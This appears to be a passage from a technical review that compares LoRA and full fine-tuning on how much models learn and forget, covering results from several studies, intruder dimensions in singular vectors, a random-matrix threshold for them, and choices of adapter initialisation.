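The best-known comparison is by Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For LoRA, they put adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They continued pretraining for up to 20 billion tokens in some runs, and in others did instruction fine-tuning for 1 to 16 passes through the data. They tried a range of learning rates for each method, since a badly chosen rate could make either one look worse than it is.

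They measured learning with GSM8K and with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. They measured forgetting by the average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. Each cell below gives the score on the new task, then the average score on the three old benchmarks, both in percent.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
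|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 / 63.5 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 26.3 / 54.5 |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 / 63.7 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 29.3 / 61.8 |
| Code instructions, 4 epochs | 35.8 / 65.2 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 47.0 / 51.2 |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 epochs | 58.0 / 61.6 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 64.2 / 59.0 |

On code, full fine-tuning caused far more forgetting than LoRA did at any rank. The forgetting kept increasing with further training on the code instructions, and after 16 epochs the scores on the old benchmarks were 41% for full fine-tuning and 51% for LoRA at rank 64. On mathematics, there was almost no gap. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 256 had caused the same amount of forgetting, although full fine-tuning scored 9 points higher on GSM8K. The mathematical web pages probably caused so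 little forgetting because they consist mostly of English sentences, which are closer to the pretraining text than Python is.

The table also shows that LoRA can limit how much a model learns. The original model scored 14.5% on GSM8K, and training the rank-16 adapter on 20 billion tokens of mathematics barely changed that score.

### Learning less as a reason for forgetting less

A low rate of forgetting is not much of an achievement on its own, because a model that learns little has little to forget. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several tasks in turn, and its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more.

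Biderman and colleagues addressed this by plotting retention against learning for every length of training, so that readers can compare how much two models forgot when they had learned about the same amount. The table below makes this comparison for rank 256, with the same two scores in each cell.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 22.4 / 61.7 (20 billion tokens) | 21.8 / 59.9 (4 billion tokens) |
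| Mathematics | 20.3 / 62.0 (16 billion tokens) | 22.4 / 62.9 (4 billion tokens) |
| Code instructions | 49.8 / 63.1 (4 epochs) | 49.7 / 44.6 (8 epochs) |
| Mathematics instructions | 62.5 / 59.9 (4 epochs) | 64.1 / 59.9 (2 epochs) |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed five times as much data to catch up with full fine-tuning, and once it did, its advantage in retention shrank from 7.2 points to 1.8. About three-quarters of the original gap therefore came from LoRA having learned less. When the models are trained on code instructions, this difference in learning explains none of the gap, because both have the same HumanEval score and LoRA is still 18.5 points ahead on the old benchmarks.

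On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned slightly more than LoRA and retained at least as much. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics. But the mathematics differences are small, sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions is more than one percentage point, and each condition was run only once.

They also used the code instructions to compare LoRA with two standard ways of restraining training: weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off some of the links between tokens. Both learned and forgot about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning, whereas LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. This shows that LoRA isn't interchangeable with every form of regularisation. But neither weight decay nor dropout pulls the weights towards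 their pretrained values, so a penalty on the distance from W₀ would have been a harder test.

The comparison also depends on the amount of training. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of 326,000 chat, mathematics and code examples, full fine-tuning performed best after two epochs, and at that point it had forgotten less than LoRA. LoRA needed four epochs to reach its best performance. By the sixth epoch, full fine-tuning had forgotten the most. Comparing the methods after the same number of epochs can therefore overstate how much full fine-tuning has to forget to reach its best performance.

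### Equal accuracy on the new task

Training both methods to the same accuracy addresses the confound most directly, and Shuttleworth and colleagues did this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on six classification tasks, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA with ranks from 1 to 64. They measured forgetting by the model's loss when predicting hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA on all six tasks.

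On four tasks, every LoRA model came within about a point of full fine-tuning in accuracy. On the other two, some LoRA models were 3 to 4 points behind. That gap is unlikely to explain a result that also held on the closely matched tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues also reported less forgetting with LoRA in Llama-2-7B, but they used the models Biderman and colleagues had trained, so this isn't independent support.

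In other runs, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA's advantage depends on its settings. With rank 8 on one task, high learning rates gave about the same final accuracy but made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. Changing the scaling constant α from twice the rank to a fixed 8 also increased forgetting while leaving accuracy about the same. They link the extra forgetting to intruder dimensions. So two LoRA models with the same rank and similar accuracy on the new task can forget very different amounts.

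In other work, models trained with LoRA have forgotten about as much as fully fine-tuned models when both learned about the same amount. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) used full fine-tuning and rank-16 LoRA, at the same learning rate, to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B new answers from four question sets.

| Question set | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
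| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |

The LoRA adapters were only on the attention matrices, so the feed-forward matrices did not change, yet LoRA forgot about as much as full fine-tuning. The two methods matched very closely in how much they learned, and LoRA's low rank gave no consistent protection against forgetting.

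*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports comparable forgetting for LoRA and full fine-tuning, with adapters on all the linear layers. It suggests that the models could already translate well, so the task required a smaller shift than code or mathematics would. This explanation fits Biderman and colleagues' results for code better than their results for mathematics, where they also found little difference between the two methods.

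### Giving full fine-tuning a lower learning rate

In most of these comparisons, each method gets the learning rate that works best for the new task. That rate does not necessarily give the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. A slightly lower rate might reduce performance on the new task only a little and preserve much of the old knowledge.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tested this on a small GPT-2 model that they pretrained and then fine-tuned on mathematics, code and general instructions. They kept the results from every learning rate and from intermediate checkpoints. For each method, they drew the frontier, the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method beat on both learning and forgetting. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

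The same held for Llama-2-7B on the mathematics instructions Biderman and colleagues had used. When Liu and colleagues kept only the best learning rate for the new task, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. The two groups therefore agree on the measurements but disagree about which runs to compare.

Full fine-tuning gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, provided it used the same optimiser as pretraining. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and another with Muon, a newer optimiser. In each case, switching to the other optimiser for fine-tuning made the trade-off worse. Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

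This weakens the case for LoRA considerably, but it doesn't settle the matter for code, because at 7 billion weights Liu and colleagues tested only mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had a slight edge. But in Biderman and colleagues' own search, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005 on code instructions and 0.00001 on mathematics instructions. The rate for code is five times higher and would move the weights further, which may partly explain why full fine-tuning forgot so much more on code.

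A lower learning rate doesn't always prevent full fine-tuning from forgetting. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and measured how much of its original accuracy on photographs of everyday things it kept. After training on satellite images, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy on the new task and kept 41.2% of the old accuracy, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Even at the lowest learning rate tried, full fine-tuning kept only 55%. An even lower rate might have helped, but this is the strongest evidence that a poor choice of learning rate doesn't always fully explain LoRA's advantage. After training on traffic signs, LoRA kept 67.2% of the old accuracy and full fine-tuning kept 7.0%, but LoRA was 14 points less accurate on the signs, which makes that comparison much less even.

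### When LoRA learns as much

How much less LoRA learns than full fine-tuning depends on how much there is to learn. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On ordinary instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same pace. Lower-rank LoRA followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

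Thinking Machines' explanation is that the adapter runs out of capacity. A dataset's total loss during the first epoch is an upper bound on the information needed to memorise it, typically about one bit per token. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model the size of Llama-2-7B can hold about 80 million bits, which implies about 1.3 billion for rank 256. The rank-16 adapter could therefore just about hold the 73 million tokens of code instructions. But the 20 billion tokens of Python could contain up to 20 billion bits, more than 15 times the capacity of the rank-256 adapter.

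This is a generous estimate of what a model needs, because learning general patterns takes less room than memorising every token. It fits the broad result that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining and can match it in instruction tuning. But it doesn't explain every result. The rank-256 adapter should still have had room after one billion tokens of Python, yet it scored 14.3% on HumanEval, no better than after a quarter of a billion. Full fine-tuning rose from 15.2% to 17.2% over the same interval.

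Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001 in those runs. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, about ten times higher in Thinking Machines' experiments, so the adapters may have been learning slowly. Slow learning would also have helped the model retain old knowledge.

How much LoRA learns also depends on which matrices it adapts. In Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices learned less than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even though both sets had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further benefit. Training with large batches of examples also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank didn't help.

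With suitable settings, LoRA can learn nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement across Qwen3 models of different sizes, while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. They estimate that one of these runs supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, about one for each graded answer, while a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters.

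LoRA can also save computation. For each token, full fine-tuning of an N × N matrix takes about 3N² multiplications, N² to compute the output and 2N² to compute the gradients. LoRA skips the gradient for the frozen matrix and takes about 2N² + 6Nr multiplications, where r is the rank. With N = 4,096, that is 67% as many as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The saving may not appear in practice, since Biderman and colleagues found that standard LoRA software tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size. The saving also disappears if LoRA needs twice as many epochs.

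These experiments measured how well models learned, but not how much they forgot. Thinking Machines suggests that LoRA on all layers at first learns almost exactly as full fine-tuning does, because the dot products between different examples' gradients are about the same under both methods. In the linearised regime, those dot products also determine how training on new text changes the answers to old questions. If the theory is right, LoRA should at first forget about as much as full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning.

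### Adapters of similar rank can forget different amounts

Comparing LoRA's many variants is another way to separate the effect of rank from that of other factors. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and medicine. They measured forgetting with a general score, the average of three benchmarks covering instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. These are their supervised results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

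| Method | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.6 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 42.3 | 41.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44.9 | 34.9 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 35.5 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 44.5 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 18.1 |
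| Orthogonal fine-tuning | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

On medicine, LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning and learned much less. Lowering the rank didn't consistently improve retention, since LoRA learned more and retained more at rank 32 than at rank 16. The Llama results are worse for LoRA. After mathematics training, its general score was 36% to 38%, below full fine-tuning's 40%, and its mathematics score was lower than before training.

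Orthogonal fine-tuning, which multiplies W₀ by a trained matrix made up of small rotations, gave the best trade-off. Rotations leave the singular values of W₀ unchanged, which Huang and colleagues think helps to preserve old abilities. The update generally has full rank, even though the method trained only 17.6 million parameters in this case. If the result is reliable, a full-rank update protected old knowledge better than a low-rank one with a similar number of trainable parameters.

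Huang and colleagues' comparison of adapter methods may not be reliable. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, point out that it used the same supervised learning rate for every method and ran each configuration once. Li, Lu and Liu chose a separate learning rate for each of six methods and trained each with three random seeds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code, and an image generator on pictures of particular objects. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, and preserving the singular values more closely didn't reliably improve retention. They didn't test full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether LoRA forgets less than it does.

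Poor controls are common in this literature. Li, Lu and Liu reviewed 64 papers that proposed adapter methods and found that only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that LoRA and its variants were more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings, and that well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

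One difference remained with the better tuning in Li, Lu and Liu's experiments: PiSSA often forgot more than LoRA, though by less than in the table. PiSSA trains the same kind of thin matrices as LoRA but starts them from the strongest singular directions of W₀ instead of from a product of zero. Its update can have at most twice the rank of LoRA's, which is still tiny compared with the full matrix. An adapter's starting point influences which directions it tends to change, so it can affect forgetting even when the rank stays low.

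A comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning can't isolate rank, because switching methods also changes the learning rate, the scaling, how the weights respond to each gradient and often which matrices are trained. Varying the rank within LoRA is a cleaner test. In Biderman and colleagues' runs, higher ranks usually learned more and forgot more. After four epochs on code instructions, however, raising the rank from 64 to 256 increased the HumanEval score by 8 points and left retention almost unchanged, at 63.2% and 63.1%. Liu and colleagues found that higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting in GPT-2. If low rank itself protected old knowledge, that trade-off should have worsened as the rank rose.

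## When does a low-rank update do more damage than a full-rank one?

In some runs at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning even when both learned the new task equally well. One likely reason is that LoRA concentrates its update in a few channels. If training makes one of those channels strong enough, it becomes a leading direction of the fine-tuned matrix, ahead of directions from pretraining. Shuttleworth and colleagues discovered these new leading directions in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, which calls them intruder dimensions.

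### How to find an intruder

The test computes the singular value decompositions of the pretrained matrix W₀ and the fine-tuned matrix W, then measures the cosine similarity between each of the k strongest singular vectors of W and every singular vector of W₀. A vector of W is an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold ε. Shuttleworth and colleagues usually examined the ten strongest vectors in each matrix, tried a wide range of ε, and counted the intruders across the whole model.

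The test compares each new vector with every old one, so a change in their order alone doesn't distort the result. *VeFA* (2025) also points out that simpler comparisons have this problem.

A new vector can be close to none of the old ones, even though the old ones together span the whole space, because in many dimensions it can be a mixture of very many of them. In three dimensions, every vector has a cosine of at least 0.58 (ignoring signs) with one of three perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, that minimum is 1/64, and a random vector's largest cosine with any of the perpendicular directions is typically only about 0.06.

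The test can also flag harmless mixtures of old vectors. An even mixture of five has a cosine of only 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder at ε = 0.5 although it contains nothing new. Such mixtures form most easily among the weaker directions, whose singular values are close together, so intruders among the top ten directions are better evidence of a real change than intruders further down.

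LoRA consistently produced intruders in the top ten at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa-base and up to 256 in Llama-2-7B. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. Code was a partial exception, because when Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the top ten in Llama-2-7B trained on code instructions, full fine-tuning and LoRA had similar numbers of intruders. They suggest that code is so different from ordinary text that full fine-tuning also has to make large changes.

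For example, adding λvvᵀ to W₀ creates an intruder if v is a random direction and λ is larger than any singular value of W₀. The new direction is nearly at right angles to all the old ones, and its larger singular value makes it the leading direction of the sum. With LoRA, intruders develop gradually. In the runs that Shuttleworth and colleagues tracked, the intruder's singular value grew during training, and the intruder moved up the ranking of singular values.

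LoRA's update is the product of two matrices, B and A, which also tends to concentrate it in a few directions. If one direction is twice as strong as the next in both B and A, and the two line up, it is four times as strong in BA. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal and trained only B, the number of high-ranking intruders dropped sharply. Fixing the scaling constant α at 8 had the opposite effect. Intruders appeared at every rank, and even adapters of rank 768 had an effective rank below 100, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

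In the main RoBERTa runs, intruders became rarer as the rank rose, but the learning rate fell at the same time. The recipe set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate fixed, so the learning rate was 64 times as high at rank 1 as at rank 64. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, so low rank alone may not explain the trend.

### Do intruders cause the forgetting?

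Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa at several learning rates and counted the intruders after each pass through the data. The count had a rank correlation of 0.971 with the loss on pretraining text, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. In Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The count didn't correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model. But a higher learning rate or longer training also makes the whole update larger, so these correlations can't separate the effect of intruders from that of size.

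A more direct test is to weaken the intruders after training. In each matrix that had one, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and changed the matrix to

W₀ + Δ + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B with λ = 0.3, as percentage changes from the unmodified LoRA model.

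| Training data and LoRA rank | Accuracy on the new task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics, 64 | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics, 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code, 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, 64 | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Code, 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shuttleworth and colleagues highlight a result in which forgetting fell by a third and accuracy by 0.1%, the most favourable of the six for accuracy. A gentler setting, λ = 0.7, reduced forgetting by 4% to 28% in these models and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7%. In RoBERTa, the same setting removed a third of the forgetting caused by a rank-8 adapter trained to match questions, with no loss of accuracy.

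As a control, they shrank a pretrained direction about as strong as the intruder. This increased forgetting and usually hurt the new task more than shrinking the intruder did. So the model's performance depends more on its pretrained directions than on the full strength of its intruders. But shrinking an intruder also undoes part of the update, which would probably reduce forgetting even if intruders weren't special. A better control would shrink the whole update until its norm had fallen by the same amount.

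Intruders also don't account for all of the forgetting. In RoBERTa, cutting only the top intruder in each matrix to a tenth of its strength removed between 10% and 52% of the forgetting. Other intruders in the same matrices may cause some of the rest.

### Training on several tasks in a row

If each round of LoRA adds intruders, they should build up over a sequence of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn: judging whether one sentence follows from another, matching questions, classifying film reviews, two tests of common sense, and checking facts. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. Before testing the model on any task, they retrained its small output layer for that task, so a low score would mean the network's internal features had become less useful.

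LoRA and full fine-tuning scored equally well after the first task. After that, LoRA lost its earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest. Each adapter added its own intruders, while full fine-tuning kept most of the pretrained structure. The training recipe was the same as before, so the lowest ranks presumably also had the highest learning rates, which may explain part of the difference between ranks.

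*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, by Ashish Pandey, found instead that LoRA caused far less forgetting than full fine-tuning when BERT was trained on four tasks in sequence. In a repeat with RoBERTa, the average loss was 1.7 points with LoRA and 24.2 with full fine-tuning.

Differences in training recipes probably explain much of the disagreement. Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both adapters and full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues used 0.00015 for a rank-8 adapter and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. They also put adapters on all the main matrices, while Pandey adapted only the query and value projections. Pandey's runs were also short, with at most 2,000 examples for the last task, and in Shuttleworth's experiments a rank-8 adapter gained more intruders as its dataset grew. Pandey's adapters probably moved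 the model much less, which would fit their lower final accuracy.

Pandey also froze different shares of the weights without using LoRA. Models with 86.5% or 93% of their weights frozen forgot about as much as fully fine-tuned models, but forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% were frozen. Training only the output layer protected old tasks about as well as LoRA. Much of LoRA's advantage in these experiments may therefore come from leaving most weights unchanged, whatever the rank of the update. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, forgetting with LoRA stayed near zero through the fourth task but jumped at the fifth.

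A higher rank doesn't guarantee that LoRA will spread its changes across more directions. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the gradients of LoRA's matrices had an effective rank near 1 regardless of the adapter's rank. Raising the rank from 1 to 32 made almost no difference to forgetting when the tasks used nearly perpendicular directions. Rank made more difference on real benchmarks, where forgetting typically varied by 10% to 19% between ranks.

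Results from image models are mixed. In *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026) trained two sizes of vision transformer, an image network built much like a language model. The tasks were recognising birds, land use in satellite images, natural scenes and sports. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

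| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | PiSSA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 86 million weights | 7.4 | 14.9 | 20.9 |
| ViT-Large, 303 million weights | 6.9 | 2.3 | 23.4 |

LoRA forgot twice as much as full fine-tuning in the smaller model and a third as much in the larger one. Ahmad and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They list only one learning rate for each method, and that rate may have suited LoRA better in the larger model. In the smaller model, LoRA forgot less as its rank rose, and they suggest that a small rank forces different tasks to share a few directions. Two other methods forgot half as much as LoRA with less than a fifth as many trainable parameters, so having few trainable parameters wasn't the problem.

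### How strong must an update be to create an intruder?

The example with λvvᵀ makes λ larger than every old singular value, which guarantees an intruder, but a smaller λ can be enough. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the singular values of the pretrained matrix to calculate how strong the update has to be.

Take an update with a single channel of strength θ, pointing in random directions, and imagine turning θ up from zero. While the channel is weak, it only tilts the old singular vectors slightly. Once it is strong enough, the combined matrix gains a singular value z above all the old ones, and a new vector comes with it. For a large square matrix with old singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, random-matrix theory relates the two by

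1/θ = average over i of z/(z² − σᵢ²)

As z rises, the right-hand side falls, so a larger z needs a stronger update. The weakest update that can push a singular value above the old ones therefore has the strength θ that the formula gives for a z just above the largest old value. Xie and Alanwar call this critical strength θ̄. For LoRA, they predict an intruder once the largest singular value of the scaled product (α/r)BA exceeds θ̄.

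Suppose the old singular values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and z is 1.01. The average is then about 2.65, and θ̄ is 1/2.65, or 0.38. A new channel can therefore stand out with little more than a third of the strength of the top old one, because it adds to what the old channels already do and doesn't have to exceed their strength by itself.

One term in the formula becomes infinite when z equals the top singular value, so anyone using the formula has to choose how far above that value to set z. In five of the models that Xie and Alanwar studied, moving z from 0.01% to 3% above the top value typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, so no single version of the prediction can be much more precise than that.

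They tested it on 9,840 adapted matrices from 18 adapters for seven models. For each matrix, they scaled the finished update up and down and noted the strength at which an intruder first appeared among the top ten vectors. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Guessing the adapter's median measured threshold for every matrix would have been right for 83%, but that guess requires measuring the thresholds first. The rule that θ must exceed the top singular value was right for 71%.

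A second version of the formula ignores isolated large singular values. Taking the geometric mean of the two versions raised the hit rate to 98%, and to 99.7% on six adapters that other people had trained. Real adapters usually produced intruders at strengths lower than the original version predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

An update's direction matters as well as its strength. Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, all with a Frobenius norm of twice the threshold. When all of the norm was in one random channel, intruders appeared at half strength, as predicted. When it was spread over 16 random channels, the update had to be three times as strong to produce them. When the update lined up with the strongest pretrained directions, it produced no intruder at any strength.

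This experiment counted intruders but didn't measure forgetting, so it doesn't show that aligned updates are safe. In the small matrix M from the start of the report, an update along (0, 0, 1) erased the weakest channel without introducing any new direction.

### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data as the adapters. The updates spread over about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, measured by participation ratio. Outside the leading pretrained directions, the update's strongest channel typically reached only 0.5% of the threshold for creating an intruder in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

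They attribute this to the spreading, and say that LoRA puts a comparable amount of energy into far fewer directions. Their figures suggest that the size of the update also matters. An update with a participation ratio of 385 has a Frobenius norm at most √385, or about 20, times its largest singular value. Even if the whole Qwen update went into a single channel, it would reach only about 10% of the threshold. The estimate is rough because the strongest channel may lie along the pretrained directions that the measurement leaves out. But it suggests that full fine-tuning avoids intruders partly because its updates are small, which fits its usually much lower learning rates.

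### How much harm comes from crossing it?

Xie and Alanwar compared the harm from different matrices in a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B. They scaled up either the matrices predicted to be above the threshold or the remaining ones, adding the same total Frobenius norm in each case. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the matrices predicted to be above the threshold, but only to 39 when they scaled the others. These are loss increases of 7.6 and 2.1 nats per token.

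The two groups in that comparison were very unequal, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that intruders matter more than size. Of Mistral-7B's 224 adapted matrices, 221 were above the threshold, so all of the norm added to the second group went into only three matrices. In Qwen2.5-7B the split was a more even 143 to 53, and perplexity rose by 4.20 for the first group and 2.69 for the second, a ratio of 1.56. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was about 1.5. These ratios may understate the difference, because matching the norms pushed some matrices in the second group past their own thresholds. They suggest that strong, concentrated updates do modest extra harm in most models.

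The threshold is more useful for predicting how far an adapter can be scaled up before the model degrades. Xie and Alanwar scaled up each of 16 adapters until perplexity on Wikipedia text was 50% above the base model's. The strength at which this happened had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median measured threshold, and was typically 1.4 times that threshold.

The effects of the same training recipe also vary widely between models. With rank-256 adapters trained on mathematics, 91% of Mistral's matrices had intruder dimensions, and its HellaSwag score fell by 9.2 points. None of OLMo 2 7B's matrices had them, and its score did not fall.

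In Mistral, with the learning rate held fixed and α set to twice the rank, the share of matrices with intruders rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256, because the strongest channel of the update grew. In the RoBERTa runs, where the learning rate fell as the rank rose, higher ranks brought fewer intruders. The effect of rank on intruders therefore seems to depend on the learning rate used with it.

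Xie and Alanwar then used the threshold to set a separate limit on α for each matrix. With these limits, Mistral's Wikipedia perplexity rose by 1.77 instead of 4.71, and its performance on the new task was slightly better. But lowering α by the same average amount in every matrix worked about as well. Halving the learning rate limited the rise to 1.12 and reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. The model's GSM8K score also went up, from 64.6% to 68.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the update smaller. In Qwen, which was already well below its thresholds, halving the learning rate made little difference.

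Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, propose a more targeted limit that caps the adapter's singular values during training. They derive a theoretical link between forgetting and uncontrolled growth in these values, and report that their method improves both retention and learning.

### Choosing which directions LoRA starts from

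PiSSA and some other variants of LoRA take r channels of the pretrained matrix W₀, train them as the product BA, and freeze the rest. At the start, the two parts add up to W₀, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. PiSSA trains the strongest channels to learn faster, while MiLoRA trains the weakest, on the theory that old knowledge depends on them least. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) recounts that the MiLoRA paper reported better task performance with less forgetting.

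Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, tried slices from the whole range, each with 32 channels. They started with a vision transformer that could already classify images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on 11 other image collections. Slices from the middle worked best. The model lost an average of 2.6 to 2.8 points of ImageNet accuracy with slices starting at the 128th, 256th or 512th channel, compared with 6.5 with PiSSA, 7.1 with full fine-tuning and 8.8 with standard LoRA. Average accuracy on the new tasks was within a point across all these methods. The model usually forgot more with MiLoRA than with the middle slices, but less than with PiSSA. After fine-tuning on Caltech-101, for example, it lost 5.8 points of ImageNet accuracy with MiLoRA, 4.0 with the slice starting at the 256th channel and 7.2 with PiSSA.

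When Quercia and colleagues deleted channels from the original model one at a time, deleting the strong ones reduced ImageNet accuracy the most, which suggests that changing the strongest channels would do harm. MiLoRA was not the safest choice, even though it starts from the weakest channels. An adapter can turn towards other directions as it trains, and starting from either the strongest or the weakest channels changed the very strongest pretrained channels more than starting from the middle did.

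How PiSSA compares with standard LoRA is less clear. PiSSA forgot less than LoRA in these experiments, but it forgot more in the image sequences that Ahmad and colleagues tested, and often more in the better-tuned comparison by Li, Lu and Liu. Quercia and colleagues used one learning rate for all their image runs, which may not have suited every method.

In reinforcement learning, both PiSSA and MiLoRA can fail where standard LoRA stays stable. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) disputes one explanation for MiLoRA's failure, which is that its starting product is almost zero, so training soon pulls it towards the strongest channels. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, that product had an average Frobenius norm of 5.11, which isn't negligible, and standard LoRA starts from exactly zero without failing.

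The effect of the choice of slice also depends on the learning rate. Quercia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics with slices of 128 channels and measured forgetting by how badly the trained model predicted the tokens the original model would have chosen. Each figure is an average over four runs.

| Starting slice | Learning rate | Mathematics accuracy | Forgetting (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
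| Strongest channels (PiSSA) | Low | 39.5% | 3.26 |
| Strongest channels (PiSSA) | High | 21.3% | 7.23 |
| From channel 1,024 | High | 42.8% | 3.84 |
| From channel 2,048 | High | 42.5% | 3.64 |
| From channel 3,072 | High | 43.0% | 3.61 |
| Weakest channels (MiLoRA) | High | 32.0% | 5.00 |

The poor averages at the two ends include runs in which the gradients exploded and training collapsed. At the low learning rate, PiSSA was stable and forgot less than any of the middle slices did at the high rate, though it also learned a little less. In this model, starting in the middle seems to help mainly because training stays stable at a higher learning rate.

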